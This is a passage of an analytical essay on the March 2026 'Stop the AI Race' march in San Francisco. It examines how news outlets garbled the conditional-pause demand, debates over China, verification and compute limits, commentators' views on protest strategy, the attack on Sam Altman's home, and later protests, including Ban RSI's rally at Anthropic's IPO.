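Krueger gave no example of a larger protest, and "imagine" suggests that he didn't have one in mind. The obvious local candidate is QuitGPT's protest outside OpenAI on 3 March, though it wasn't a march across the city. The photographer Thomas Hunter, in the caption to *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01* (2026), put that crowd at around one hundred, which is nearly three times Platformer's figure but still lower than Shapira's for 21 March. If Krueger was right about larger protests, they were probably elsewhere.

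## How news outlets reported the march

The local television station KGO (ABC7) is the only news organisation that clearly had a reporter at the march. Most other outlets relied on its report, the organisers' event page or Trazzi's posts on X, and several relied on each other's coverage. Readers could therefore learn a lot about what Trazzi wanted but very little about the other marchers.

### SFist's preview and ABC7's report

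The local news site SFist published a preview on 20 March, and all its quotes about the march came from the event page. It complained that the organisers had not been "explicit about what they would want accomplished during a pause". The complaint was fair, because the page asked for a pause without saying how the time should be used. Aaron Scher of MIRI gives one answer in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, where he says people might need a lot of time to work out how to develop AI safely.

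SFist expected more protests against the industry, "particularly as more human jobs get lost to bots", although the event page doesn't mention jobs. SFist also recalled San Franciscans' protests in the early 2010s against the shuttle buses that carried tech workers to offices on the Peninsula, south of the city. The buses clogged the streets and came to symbolise the wealth that was driving up everyone else's housing costs.

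SFist acknowledged that the march was "fairly different" from the earlier bus protests, and the similarities are limited. The earlier protesters had a local grievance that the city could do something about, while the marchers mostly feared that AI would kill everyone. Many of the marchers probably had more in common with the bus passengers than with the people who protested against the buses. But the comparison gave local readers a familiar way to see the march, as another dispute between the city and its tech companies.

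SFist illustrated its preview with a picture from the Instagram account of Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban and did not organise the march, but the text explained the difference between Stop AI and the organisers. San Francisco Download's *Stop the AI Race Rally Targets Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026) is a rewrite of SFist's preview that embellishes the history of the shuttle buses and adds no reporting about the march.

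ABC7 published its report on 22 March, the day after the march. Campbell interviewed Trazzi, the only marcher she quoted, and gave as much space to two people who had apparently not marched: Ahmed Banafa, a technology expert at San Jose State University, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator. Both were responding to the White House's newly released framework for national AI legislation, and neither said anything in the report about a pause.

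According to Campbell, President Trump had encouraged Congress to strengthen protections for children while limiting AI companies' liability. Banafa compared this to Section 230, which has protected social media companies from lawsuits over users' posts. He thought the country was now living with the consequences of holding the platforms to so little account. Wiener, who has supported legislation requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, said that Trump was not interested in trying to "get ahead of some of the risk".

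The framework gave ABC7 a second reason to run the story, but it made the march look like a protest about regulation. The marchers were asking three companies for a promise, and Congress could have passed or rejected everything in Campbell's account of the framework without affecting that request. The two are connected, because an international pause would need the American government's support, but Campbell didn't say so or report what Wiener thought of the demand.

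She also never explained that each company would stop only if the others did, though her report used the phrase "conditional pause" twice, once in a quotation from Trazzi. Her opening sentence described a call to "temporarily halt" development, although the organisers had not said how long the pause would last. She did not mention the other speakers or Anthropic's abandoned commitment, which was much of the reason for marching that month.

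### How the details changed in copying

Decrypt, a site best known for covering cryptocurrency, reported Trazzi's views on how a pause might work, but it gave two different lengths for his hunger strike the previous September. In *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Remmelt (2025) reposted Trazzi's announcement of the strike on 6 September 2025, five days before Trazzi said he was stopping, so any figure close to 30 days, the length of Reichstadter's strike, would come from confusing the two men.

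On 23 and 24 March, several Indian outlets covered the march. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026), written in New Delhi, quoted nobody and closely followed ABC7. Like ABC7, it reported "dozens" of protesters, mentioned a "conditional pause" without explaining it, and referred to the White House framework. It also repeated Banafa's comparison with social media without naming him.

The last paragraph of Republic World's report mentioned OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon and the government's ban on Anthropic. ABC7 had placed links to stories about both between the paragraphs of its own report, so Republic World's writer may have worked those links into the text. ABC7 had not mentioned China, but Republic World added that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were releasing their own AI agents.

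Inshorts, an app that condenses news stories into a few sentences, summarised the Republic World article the same day. *Hundreds of protesters march to OpenAI & Anthropic offices in US* (Mudgal, 2026) changed "dozens" to "hundreds" in both the headline and the text, and dropped the word "conditional". It linked to Republic World as its source, but that article does not support the change to "hundreds". Mudgal may have seen a higher figure elsewhere, and 150 or 200 people are arguably closer to "hundreds" than to "dozens".

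Firstpost, also in India, published the article from which Futurism took its description of the marchers. Tech Newsday gave a similar list, with former AI lab employees in place of former tech workers, and also misstated the demand. It first wrote that the companies should halt progress "unless all leading labs agree to pause simultaneously". Read literally, this means each company would stop until the others agreed to stop, and then resume. In the next paragraph, it wrote that the companies should promise a pause "if risks become too great". That resembles the commitment Anthropic had dropped in February, but it isn't what the marchers asked for.

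The clearest account of the demand came from exchange4media, a trade publication for the advertising and media industries. On 24 March, under the subheading "A conditional pause, not a complete halt", it correctly reported that each executive would have to pause only if every other major lab agreed to. It seems to have had no reporter in San Francisco and to have relied on Trazzi's posts on X and a quotation that ABC7 had already published.

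Trazzi told ABC7 that once everyone agreed, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI". When exchange4media quoted him, it replaced "I think" with an ellipsis, which made him seem certain about enforcement, the weakest part of his plan.

Futurism made a larger mistake on 26 March by leaving out the condition that Anthropic's rivals pause too. Its article began by saying that the protesters wanted "a complete stop to AI development" and that they wanted Amodei to commit publicly to pausing Anthropic's work. Without the condition, the marchers seem to be asking Anthropic to stop alone, and readers who knew the company's usual argument against this would have thought the marchers had no answer to it. The headline, preserved by the aggregator Briefly, was better. *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* describes Trazzi's main worry quite accurately.

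Futurism had interviewed Reichstadter during his hunger strike outside Anthropic, and it presented the march as a sequel to the strike. It quoted him twice. In the first quotation, from the ninth day of the strike and more than six months before the march, he called frontier AI systems an "entirely new class of danger". The second is undated, so readers could easily assume he said it on 21 March. Futurism attributed Trazzi's words to unnamed "local reporters", though they are recognisably what he told ABC7. It has the smoother "could be a danger" where ABC7 had "like a danger", perhaps because someone at Futurism listened to the broadcast again or an editor tidied the quotation.

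Futurism then suggested that whether Claude would one day take over "may be beside the point", because the US military was already using it to pick targets. The article ended with a link to a story about the bombing of an elementary school. QuitGPT's supporters might have welcomed this change of focus, but most of the marchers had apparently come because of the danger Futurism set aside. None of the people quoted in the article had mentioned military targets.

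Later articles contained more mistakes. Asubonteng (2026) wrote *Residents in San Francisco Protest Against the Frontier AI Race* for the Human Rights Research Center, an American non-profit, on 30 March. She stated that Anthropic had published its original Responsible Scaling Policy in February and replaced it the same month. The original dates from 2023, so her error made a promise that had lasted more than two years appear to have lasted a few weeks. She also referred to self-improving AI as "self-sufficient" AI, which the article's glossary defined as AI able to maintain itself without outside help, a different idea. The centre added a note about data centres' carbon dioxide emissions.

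Unlike most of the others, Asubonteng listed her sources, which include SFist, Firstpost, Republic World and ABC7 (listed twice). The coverage is narrower than the list suggests, because Republic World relied heavily on ABC7 and SFist published before the march.

Coinlive's *San Francisco Streets Become A Stage For AI Opposition* misdated the march to 22 March, the date of ABC7's report and of Trazzi's posts about it. It also attributed Trazzi's phrase "suicide race" to the marchers in general. Yudkowsky and Soares had already used the phrase in their book.

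Except for the "hundreds" in Inshorts, the crowd figures in these articles come from Campbell's "dozens" or Trazzi's "nearly 200". By April, "nearly 200" had become "about 200", with no source, in an Indian article whose opening survives as TelecomLive's *Dissenting voices against AI are getting louder*. The number of outlets that gave a figure therefore doesn't show whether it is right. Krueger's estimate of about 150, which may be the best, appeared in none of these articles.

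### China and verification

The main objection in the coverage was that Chinese companies would never join a pause, and that nobody could check whether they had stopped if they agreed to. Before the march, SFist wrote that a pause would require the agreement of "all Chinese companies", which it said "seems impossible". It gave no reason. Asubonteng came closer to giving one when she pointed out that American policy aims at global dominance in AI and encourages American companies to compete with China. If that is right, the United States could prevent an agreement as easily as China could.

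In an early version of its event page, Stop the AI Race recalled asking Hassabis to stop if every other lab did, "including in China and the US". The final version, which SFist quoted, mentioned only every other major company "in the world", so SFist presented China as an obstacle even though the earlier version had explicitly included it in the request. By July the group was mentioning China again, with Trazzi describing the condition as every other major AI company "(and China)" doing the same.

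If SFist was right that the Chinese would never agree, a company that made the promise would never have to act on it. The objection therefore gives chief executives no reason to refuse, though protesters could reasonably wonder whether the promise is worth marching for.

Krueger answered that the promise is only the first step. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes his proposed sequence: company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and finally the rest of the world. The essay also quotes PauseAI, which says that China would have to sign any treaty, and concludes that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. These statements rebut the accusation that the marchers wanted America to stop and let China win. But they don't show how promises by three executives on behalf of their companies would lead to a pause by both countries, since the executives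 can't commit the Chinese government to anything.

Trazzi replied in Decrypt that governments could use treaties and limits on computing power. This addresses the problem of verification better than that of China's willingness.

Limiting computing power makes sense because training a frontier model takes so much of it. PauseAI proposes a treaty under which nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. One of its tests for "more powerful" is whether training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that AI chips perform. Nvidia's H100, a chip many labs have used for training, can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ of these a second in practice. One H100 would need nearly 800 years to reach the threshold, so a company that wanted to finish in a month would need about 10,000.

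Hiding 10,000 chips is hard because they need a large building with a lot of electricity and cooling. Very few companies can make such chips. Inspectors could look for data centres and track chip sales without reading anyone's code. This is the strongest part of Trazzi's reply, and such inspections would work in China as well as in California, provided both governments let the inspectors in.

The limit itself is harder to set. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a threshold that is safe one year may not be safe a few years later. Scher acknowledges a version of this problem, saying that nobody knows at what point an AI system becomes too dangerous. He takes this as a reason to stop soon rather than go right up to that point.

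A low limit would allow more room for error but be much harder to enforce. Besides the GPT-4 threshold, PauseAI would have an international agency approve new training runs for models above a certain size, and it suggests a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Another of its tests for exceeding GPT-4 uses a trillion parameters, a thousand times as many. A university laboratory can train a model with a billion parameters, so inspectors would have to watch far more than a few enormous data centres.

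Computing limits would also do little about the chips companies already own. If governments capped only the production of new chips, labs could continue their research on the old ones, and progress would slow less than the cap might suggest. An actual pause would need rules about how companies use their existing chips, and inspectors would need a way to tell whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

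Trazzi appeals to treaties, but a treaty doesn't in itself give the United States or China a reason to agree. Scher's reason is that superintelligence would threaten people everywhere, no matter who built it, so the treaty has to cover the whole world. If both governments believed that, each would have an interest in stopping, and the main remaining problem would be verification, but better inspections wouldn't help much if only one believed it.

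Supporters of a treaty often cite nuclear weapons as the precedent. PauseAI wants an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but one that would approve each large training run in advance. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check what countries have declared, and it does not license their reactors. Its mandatory inspections also fall mainly on countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. These do not include the United States or China, the two countries an AI treaty would most need to bind. The arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow are a closer match because two rivals accepted limits and let in each other's inspectors, though this took decades of negotiation and neither gave up its arsenal.

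A much more influential group faced the same objection in July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. The first critic quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the economist Christian Catalini, asked why China would hold back if American labs did. The Next Web thought the letter partly conceded the point by acknowledging that no company or country would slow down unilaterally.

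Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Some experts mentioned in the article suggested a deal like those on nuclear arms. People inside the labs had therefore come to favour something like Trazzi's answer to the verification problem, which makes his proposal harder to dismiss as an activist's fantasy. But they were also asking for somebody to build the necessary tools, which suggests the tools weren't ready. When Trazzi told ABC7 in March that "we can enforce this", he was at best describing something governments might be able to do later, if they decided to.

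### Silence from the companies and the national press

Tech Newsday reported on 23 March that none of the three companies had responded publicly to the march. It didn't mention asking them for comment, and neither did ABC7, exchange4media or Futurism. The companies may have declined to comment, or few reporters may have asked. None of the three executives is known to have answered the marchers' question in the days that followed.

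The companies' silence was in effect a refusal, because the marchers had asked only for a public statement. It is weak evidence of what the executives thought, because agreeing would have invited questions from reporters about China and auditors, and openly refusing would have given the organisers a much better story than they already had.

Anthropic said more in the following months, though there is no sign that the march was the reason. In July, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) quoted the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, as saying that it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing. Trazzi was not satisfied with such language, and argued that month that executives who said what they expected had still not committed themselves to anything. In September, SFist's *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) introduced another of the group's marches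 with the news that Amodei had endorsed slowing down the race. SFist had previously relied on the organisers' event page for evidence that a chief executive might be sympathetic.

No major American newspaper, national broadcaster or international news agency appears to have reported on the march at the time. The Human Rights Research Center's article credits its photograph to "AP Photo/Michaël Trazzi", which suggests that the Associated Press distributed it. But the agency does not seem to have published an accompanying story, and the credit may be a mistake, since Trazzi had posted pictures of the march himself. Firstpost and Republic World have national audiences, but in India. Fortune mentioned the march in April, when Goldman profiled PauseAI and Stop AI after an attack on Altman's home, but only because a Stop AI leader said her group had taken part.

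The hunger strikes had received better coverage, with stories in Business Insider and The Verge, although only three people took part in the ones outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A hunger strike puts someone's health at risk and lasts days or weeks, so reporters who miss the first day can come later. The marchers were peaceful and friendly with the police, and the march lasted about four hours on a Saturday afternoon.

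## What AI-risk commentators made of it

People who already worried about AI discussed the march at more length than the press did, mostly on their own blogs and forums. The best known is Scott Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who writes as Scott Alexander. His blog, Astral Codex Ten, covers science, medicine, philosophy and politics as well as AI. He started it in 2021 as the successor to Slate Star Codex, one of the blogs around which the rationalist community formed. Rationalists try to reason more accurately, and many work on AI safety or follow it closely. According to the blog's *ACX Survey Results 2025*, 5,975 people took that year's reader survey. That is about forty times Krueger's estimate of the crowd on 21 March, and many more people presumably read the blog without answering the survey.

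### Alexander's notice and his photo-essay

Alexander announced the march in Astral Codex Ten's weekly open thread, where readers can discuss anything. He called the conditional pause "a reasonable ask", but thought it so unlikely to happen that protests about it would "probably do more to raise awareness than be a coherent plan". He expected to have more to say in a few months about the details of a pause.

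He didn't say which part was unlikely. His own notice reported that Hassabis had informally agreed to something similar, so a promise from another executive was plausible. If he meant an actual pause, meeting all of the marchers' demands that Saturday would not necessarily have produced one.

A protest can raise awareness only if it reaches people who don't already agree with it. This march reached few of them because the streets were quiet and the coverage was thin and often garbled.

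It is also doubtful that the public needs more awareness of AI risk. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology founder new to AI safety, cites a Gallup poll from October 2025 in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. John Sherman, who runs a group called the AI Risk Network, doubts that people need persuading that superintelligence is bad. "It's about persuading people that they can make a difference," he said in *The AI safety movement needs normies* (slang for ordinary people), an April article in Transformer. A march might do that quite well, at least for the people who take part.

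Alexander published his essay on pausing AI between his notice of the march and his account of it. The essay is a dialogue in which an opponent keeps accusing a supporter of wanting America to stop alone. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten argued over whether such opponents exist. One called the dialogue the worst straw man they had ever read, and another replied that discussions with the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks had gone almost exactly like that.

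Some of the commenters had better objections than the opponent in the dialogue. One argued that China might accept a pause now because it is behind in chips, and then use the time to catch up, unless the pause also covered chip factories and research into chipmaking. Others expected both governments to cheat. They might even agree on weak inspections deliberately, since each would want to avoid being inspected. The most advanced work would then move into secret military programmes, while safety researchers were left studying old public models. (Someone answered that this would still slow AI down, because companies could no longer profit from new models or improve them by releasing them to the public.)

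Another reader didn't believe that supporters of a mutual pause would accept continued AI development if China refused to join. This reader thought that people who publish books saying everyone will die sound as though they would rather stop anyway. The suspicion is unfair to the demand, which binds nobody until everyone else has agreed, but it points to an awkward mismatch between how frightened the marchers were and how cautious their request was.

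Alexander's account of the march is a photo-essay for paying subscribers, but he published one paragraph of it in *Open Thread 428*, covering the route, the police escort and the chants. In that paragraph he gives no opinion on whether the march had worked. The paywall was an odd choice for someone who thought awareness was the main benefit of protesting, though he may have had reasons, such as the privacy of the people in the photographs. He called the essay "The Pause AI Protest", and Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists it with "PauseAI" as one word, which is how the campaign group PauseAI writes its name. A reader who saw only the title could easily credit PauseAI with a march that Trazzi's group had organised.

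Some commenters accused Alexander of "doxxing" the companies by mentioning where their headquarters were. Doxxing means publishing private information that identifies or locates someone. Alexander had himself taken Slate Star Codex offline in 2020 because the New York Times planned to print his real name. He wrote that he took the accusation seriously, but that the addresses were on Google Maps and at the top of the companies' Wikipedia pages, so he no longer had an obligation to keep quiet about them.

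He was right. The organisers had also printed Anthropic's street address on their event page, and marchers needed to know where the office was. The worry behind the complaint had some basis, though home addresses are a much more serious matter than the location of a well-known office. On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and, Transformer reported, found a list of other AI executives' names and home addresses in his backpack.

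### Krueger on getting people to come

Krueger's *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* is mainly about recruitment. Nearly everyone had come through personal connections and hardly anyone because of flyers, so he compared filling a protest to getting people to see your band at the local bar. Hardly any strangers come because the posters look cool, so at first the audience is "whatever friends and friends of friends you can drag along". The next march could grow by reaching the friends of those friends.

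He wanted far more than that. He wrote that many people around America are worried that AI is moving too fast, and asked how to get "those millions of Americans into the streets". Watching the crowd in Dolores Park, he decided that the problem was more like an audience that hadn't started dancing than one that disliked the music. In a footnote he acknowledged that the conditional pause might not be the most resonant message for most people, but he thought it was already appealing enough to bring in many more.

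Krueger is probably right that friends brought most of the crowd, although he could have missed someone who came alone because of a flyer. He doesn't discuss one limit of the plan to grow one link at a time, which is that people in a close circle mostly have the same friends. If 150 marchers each invited ten people, they would reach fewer than 1,500 new ones, because many of those invited would have marched already or would get several invitations. A marcher who knows a lot of nurses would be more useful for recruiting than one who knows a lot of AI researchers.

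One reader replied to the essay with a different explanation for the turnout, telling Krueger that his name among the speakers was one of the reasons they came. A speaker list can therefore attract someone who may not have had a friend going. But this is only one comment, and Krueger's name means most to people who already follow the subject. Better-known speakers from the same field would probably attract more of those same people.

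People who are worried may also stay at home because they expect to stand out. *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal to AI company employees before the July march, proposed that they find colleagues and agree to go only if enough of them went, so that nobody would be the only employee in the photographs. The proposal was a smaller version of the marchers' own demand. In the spring, Alexander had advertised for a developer to work on Spartacus, an app for this kind of conditional commitment, which had already run pilots with unions and AI safety organisations.

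### A narrow message or a broad coalition

If the worried millions did come, many would be worried about things other than extinction. A first-time protester who came to call for a pause had already experienced this at the London march three weeks earlier, and described it in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), posted on the rationalist forum LessWrong. The writer expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI. They enjoyed walking among people who seemed to be against "committing suicide as a species", and happily joined in when the crowd chanted for a pause.

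The writer was more critical of the speeches. One was about monopolies, another complained that nuclear reactors would power data centres, and one speaker said Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon, although the Pentagon had just punished it for refusing. The writer stayed silent during "Stop the slop!" and felt insulted by a chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement. Extinction came up a few times, but the writer's overall impression was of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". The writer might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised jointly with a group they disliked.

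A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the march was aimed mainly at the public, journalists and politicians, not LessWrong. The volunteer favoured more joint protests, saying that this one had drawn more people and lost little of its message. Another commenter guessed from the sign-ups that supporters of Pull the Plug, the group campaigning on AI's present harms, outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. That would put safety campaigners well below the half of the London crowd that Miller's account suggests. A third recalled that the best speaker at a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI in March 2024 had talked about Palestine, and thought she was the best because she knew how to protest and the others didn't.

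The LessWrong writer suspected that speakers set the tone of a protest more than attendees do. The San Francisco march fits that idea. Its chants were about surveillance, but Krueger, Soares and Fithian all spoke, and so, according to Transformer, did Elmore of PauseAI US. All four are mainly worried about losing control of AI, so someone who came out of concern about extinction would have had little to object to.

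Outsiders might have felt out of place. Transformer described a crowd of "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white", small enough to fit comfortably in a couple of subway cars. One sign demanded a pause from anyone who wasn't "consistently candid", a phrase from the OpenAI board's explanation for firing Altman in 2023. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that rich tech workers' conversations about extinction would not get hundreds of people to a protest. He expected the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, issues he called symptoms of unaccountable investors and executives gaining too much power.

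Experimental evidence supports his view. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial by the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, and human extinction scored lowest at 14. The scale looks relative, so this doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act against extinction, but it suggests that organisers trying to draw a crowd should start with a different harm.

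The post also contrasts the 300 people on the London march with a petition that got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre project in a small Pennsylvania town. That comparison is weaker, since signing a petition takes much less time than marching. The town's residents could also hope to change a local decision, while protesters have no vote on whether xAI trains another model.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks a popular movement would be a mistake even if it drew crowds. His September 2025 essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, starts from much the same observation as McCoy, that the arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to rally many people. A movement would therefore have to borrow popular grievances, which he expects to take it over. He also argues that people join for fixed demands, while good AI policy keeps changing. His examples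 are a pause at GPT-4's level and a training limit of 10²⁵ operations, which he says events had already made unworkable. PauseAI still makes both demands. He adds that supporters cannot see the risk of extinction fall, so they would drift towards causes where they can see themselves winning.

Leicht also worries about credibility. American senators voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against blocking states from regulating AI, and he thinks they did so partly because the public opposition looked spontaneous. If AI safety funders had built that opposition, critics could have dismissed it as manufactured. Experts who had never joined a march would also get some of the blame whenever a protester said something reckless.

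Both sides can cite the attack on Altman's house. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI had to condemn the violence, which is the sort of guilt by association that Leicht had predicted. Transformer drew nearly the opposite conclusion, suggesting that such attacks may result from sounding an alarm before building a broad movement that gives frightened people something useful to do. One attack can't settle the disagreement, but Sherman's case is awkward for those who want a broad movement. The Center for AI Safety dropped him as its head of public engagement after about two weeks, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the wording.

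*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes a more basic objection, comparing AI to an approaching asteroid. If the astronomer who discovered it also campaigned about zoning, people would wonder how real the asteroid was and treat it as ordinary politics. The essay is aimed at AI safety figures who post about housing and foreign policy, so it applies less to a coalition in which each group sticks to its own subject. But someone in the crowd hears all the speeches, as the LessWrong writer did in London. A reader of Transformer's article similarly feared that AI safety would become another left-wing cause and lose the populist right, which has its own reasons to dislike AI.

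The conditional pause avoids some of these problems. Leicht concedes that the Brexit campaign united people with very different motives because it asked for one thing, and complains that AI safety has no demand as big. A worldwide pause is at least as big a demand, and the promise the marchers wanted doesn't depend on a technical limit that will soon be out of date, although an actual pause would need one. People can also want it for different reasons. Sloan, the novelist on the July march, wanted great caution because nobody really understands how the technology works and its effects on the economy and human psychology are so hard to plan for. He wrote that he came out "in support of simplicity and clarity".

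None of this would make LessWrong readers enjoy a speech about app stores, but the organisers could choose speakers who explain how their own concerns lead them to support a pause. Some of the speakers in London apparently didn't. Alexander seems to have accepted the discomfort by July. *Michael Trazzi's Shortform* quotes him warning readers that month that they would be marching beside opponents of data centres and that this was "how this basically has to work".

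## Later protests and whether the movement grew

### The attack on Altman's home

The Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's house came on 10 April, less than three weeks after the march. According to Goldman, the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, also went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he tried to break the glass doors with a chair and said he would set fire to the building. No news report puts him at the march or suggests that it influenced him, but he had joined online forums run by two of the groups that took part, PauseAI and Stop AI.

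In December 2025, he wrote in one of his 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Holly Elmore said that the server belonged to the global organisation, that PauseAI US did its organising elsewhere, and that he had never held an official role. Stop AI said that he had introduced himself on its forum and then asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting several months before the attack.

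In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place because callers had warned the police that Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's co-founder, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, said that because Eliezer Yudkowsky and others keep warning of imminent extinction, nobody should be surprised if a follower is "driven to extreme action". She did not accuse Elmore of advocating violence, but she told Goldman that anxious young people looking for a purpose could become radicals even if nobody urged them to hurt anyone.

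Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, warned against lumping together people who want to destroy technology violently and people who want to regulate or pause it. He thought ignoring the peaceful groups was the greater danger. He said the Luddites, English textile workers who objected to how employers were introducing machines, turned to violence after nobody listened.

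Weiss-Blatt's explanation is plausible, and it is hard to dismiss after two alarming incidents in five months, both involving people who had passed through these groups. But nobody has shown how much the warnings about extinction mattered in either case, compared with other factors in the two men's lives. The charge also has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. People who sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone will keep saying so, but they can control whom they associate with and how they talk. Elmore already vetted her volunteers for that reason.

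Valerie Sizemore told Goldman that some Stop AI members were anxious about their association with the attack. But both groups kept protesting. PauseAI's banner was at the next march in July, and Stop AI protested outside Anthropic in November.

### The July march

Stop the AI Race held its second San Francisco march on Saturday 11 July. Thirteen groups took part, about twice as many as are known to have come in March, and they had a wider range of grievances, with some marchers opposing data centres. The marchers met outside OpenAI in Mission Bay, crossed the Fourth Street drawbridge and walked to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

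The organisers left DeepMind off the March route because they thought Demis Hassabis had already taken the first step. Including it later suggests that his answer at Davos no longer satisfied them, which would fit Michaël Trazzi's complaint in March about executives who talked about slowing down without committing to anything.

Estimates of the crowd range from just over 100 to about 400. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026), a photo report for the local news site Mission Local, describes "hundreds" of protesters, which rules out only the lowest estimates. Trazzi had predicted about 200.

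Scott Alexander said about half of the participants came from outside AI-risk circles. In March, David Krueger thought most of the marchers expected AI to escape human control. If both were right, the mix of participants changed a good deal in four months. Alexander has written about AI risk for years and knows many people who work on it, so he is a fair judge of who belonged to those circles, but he was guessing from inside a moving crowd.

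His remark has different implications for growth depending on how many people marched. If 400 did, about 200 were from AI-risk circles, more than Krueger's estimate of the entire March crowd. If 300 did, about 150 were from those circles, and nearly all of the growth came from newcomers. If only a little over 100 did, the AI-risk contingent had shrunk to about 50, and the new groups made up for people who stayed home.

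The demand had not changed. Sloan, the novelist, quoted it in full and wrote that he would not have joined a march organised around the diffuse idea of "AI BAD". His reaction is some evidence that the broader coalition had not made the message less clear. The banners Hunter photographed outside OpenAI also came from the AI safety side: a huge orange one for PauseAI and a blue one reading "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE", Krueger's slogan.

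In March, Trazzi was trying to persuade three chief executives to make a promise, but by the summer he was more interested in raising political attention. This was close to Alexander's view in the spring that such protests would probably be more useful for raising awareness than as a plan. The change also made the size and variety of the crowd matter more, because a politician will want to know how many voters care, while one person with a good argument could persuade a chief executive.

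### Two Thursdays in the autumn

The group held its next protest on the morning of Thursday 17 September, having announced it two days earlier. The protesters gathered outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the business software company Salesforce, on its last day. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), a report for the television station KTVU, put the crowd at about two dozen. Salesforce was not one of the companies the group had been asking to pause, so the group presumably chose the conference for its audience.

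The protest on Thursday 19 November was larger. Anthropic's shares began trading that day, after what KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) called the largest public offering ever. AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) estimated that around a hundred people protested outside the company's offices on Howard Street. KQED and another Mission Local report, Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026), both put the number at over 100. Unusually, several outlets had reporters there, and their estimates roughly agreed.

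A campaign called Ban RSI organised the rally. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, a process Trazzi had warned about in March. The campaign evidently drew on the same supporters, since some people in the crowd carried Stop the AI Race signs and Krueger spoke. The campaign's website lists no organisers, and it is unclear whether Trazzi's group helped plan the rally.

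*Their IPO. Our lives*, Ban RSI's announcement of the rally, relied mostly on Anthropic's own prospectus for investors. On page 7, Anthropic said each version of its Claude models "assists in building the next" and called this a major advantage. On page 32, it acknowledged concerns, including inside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that these risks would grow as AI took over more of the research. Ban RSI's calendar entry asked people to bring one other person and a sign reading "PAGE 32".

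The same entry listed the rally from eleven until noon. The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026), which follows KQED closely, reported that around noon dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway and refused to move for the building's security guards. Police arrested four of them at about 2:30. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released. By the time of the arrests, most of the crowd had left.

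One of the four was Guido Reichstadter, who had begun his hunger strike at the same address 14 months earlier. Pho called him a co-founder of Stop AI, and members of that group were still picketing the building after the arrests. But Stop AI had said in April that it removed him in 2025, so his arrest doesn't show that the group planned the blockade. Ban RSI's page doesn't show that either, since it invited people to a rally and did not mention blocking doors.

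Police also arrested at least four people at the Nasdaq exchange in New York that day, so the two protests are easy to confuse. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* that a group called Stop Funding Billionaires organized the New York protest. The group was mainly worried that pension funds would buy Anthropic's shares and that teachers and firefighters would pay when the AI bubble burst. One of those arrested called for a freeze on "reckless AI development", but spoke about surveillance, bombing and water use and did not mention AI escaping control.

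### A different demand

Ban RSI wanted a ban on using any model more powerful than today's for AI research, rather than a conditional pause. Companies could keep developing stronger models. The campaign says this would stop AI progress from speeding up but would not slow it down. Ban RSI's *Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7*, the later version of its page, suggests that companies could enforce the rule by building in safeguards that make their models refuse AI research requests, as they already do for hacking, and that testers would try to break these safeguards. Research that clearly makes AI safer without making it more powerful would remain legal, but a lot of research makes AI both safer and more powerful, so somebody would have to make many difficult rulings.

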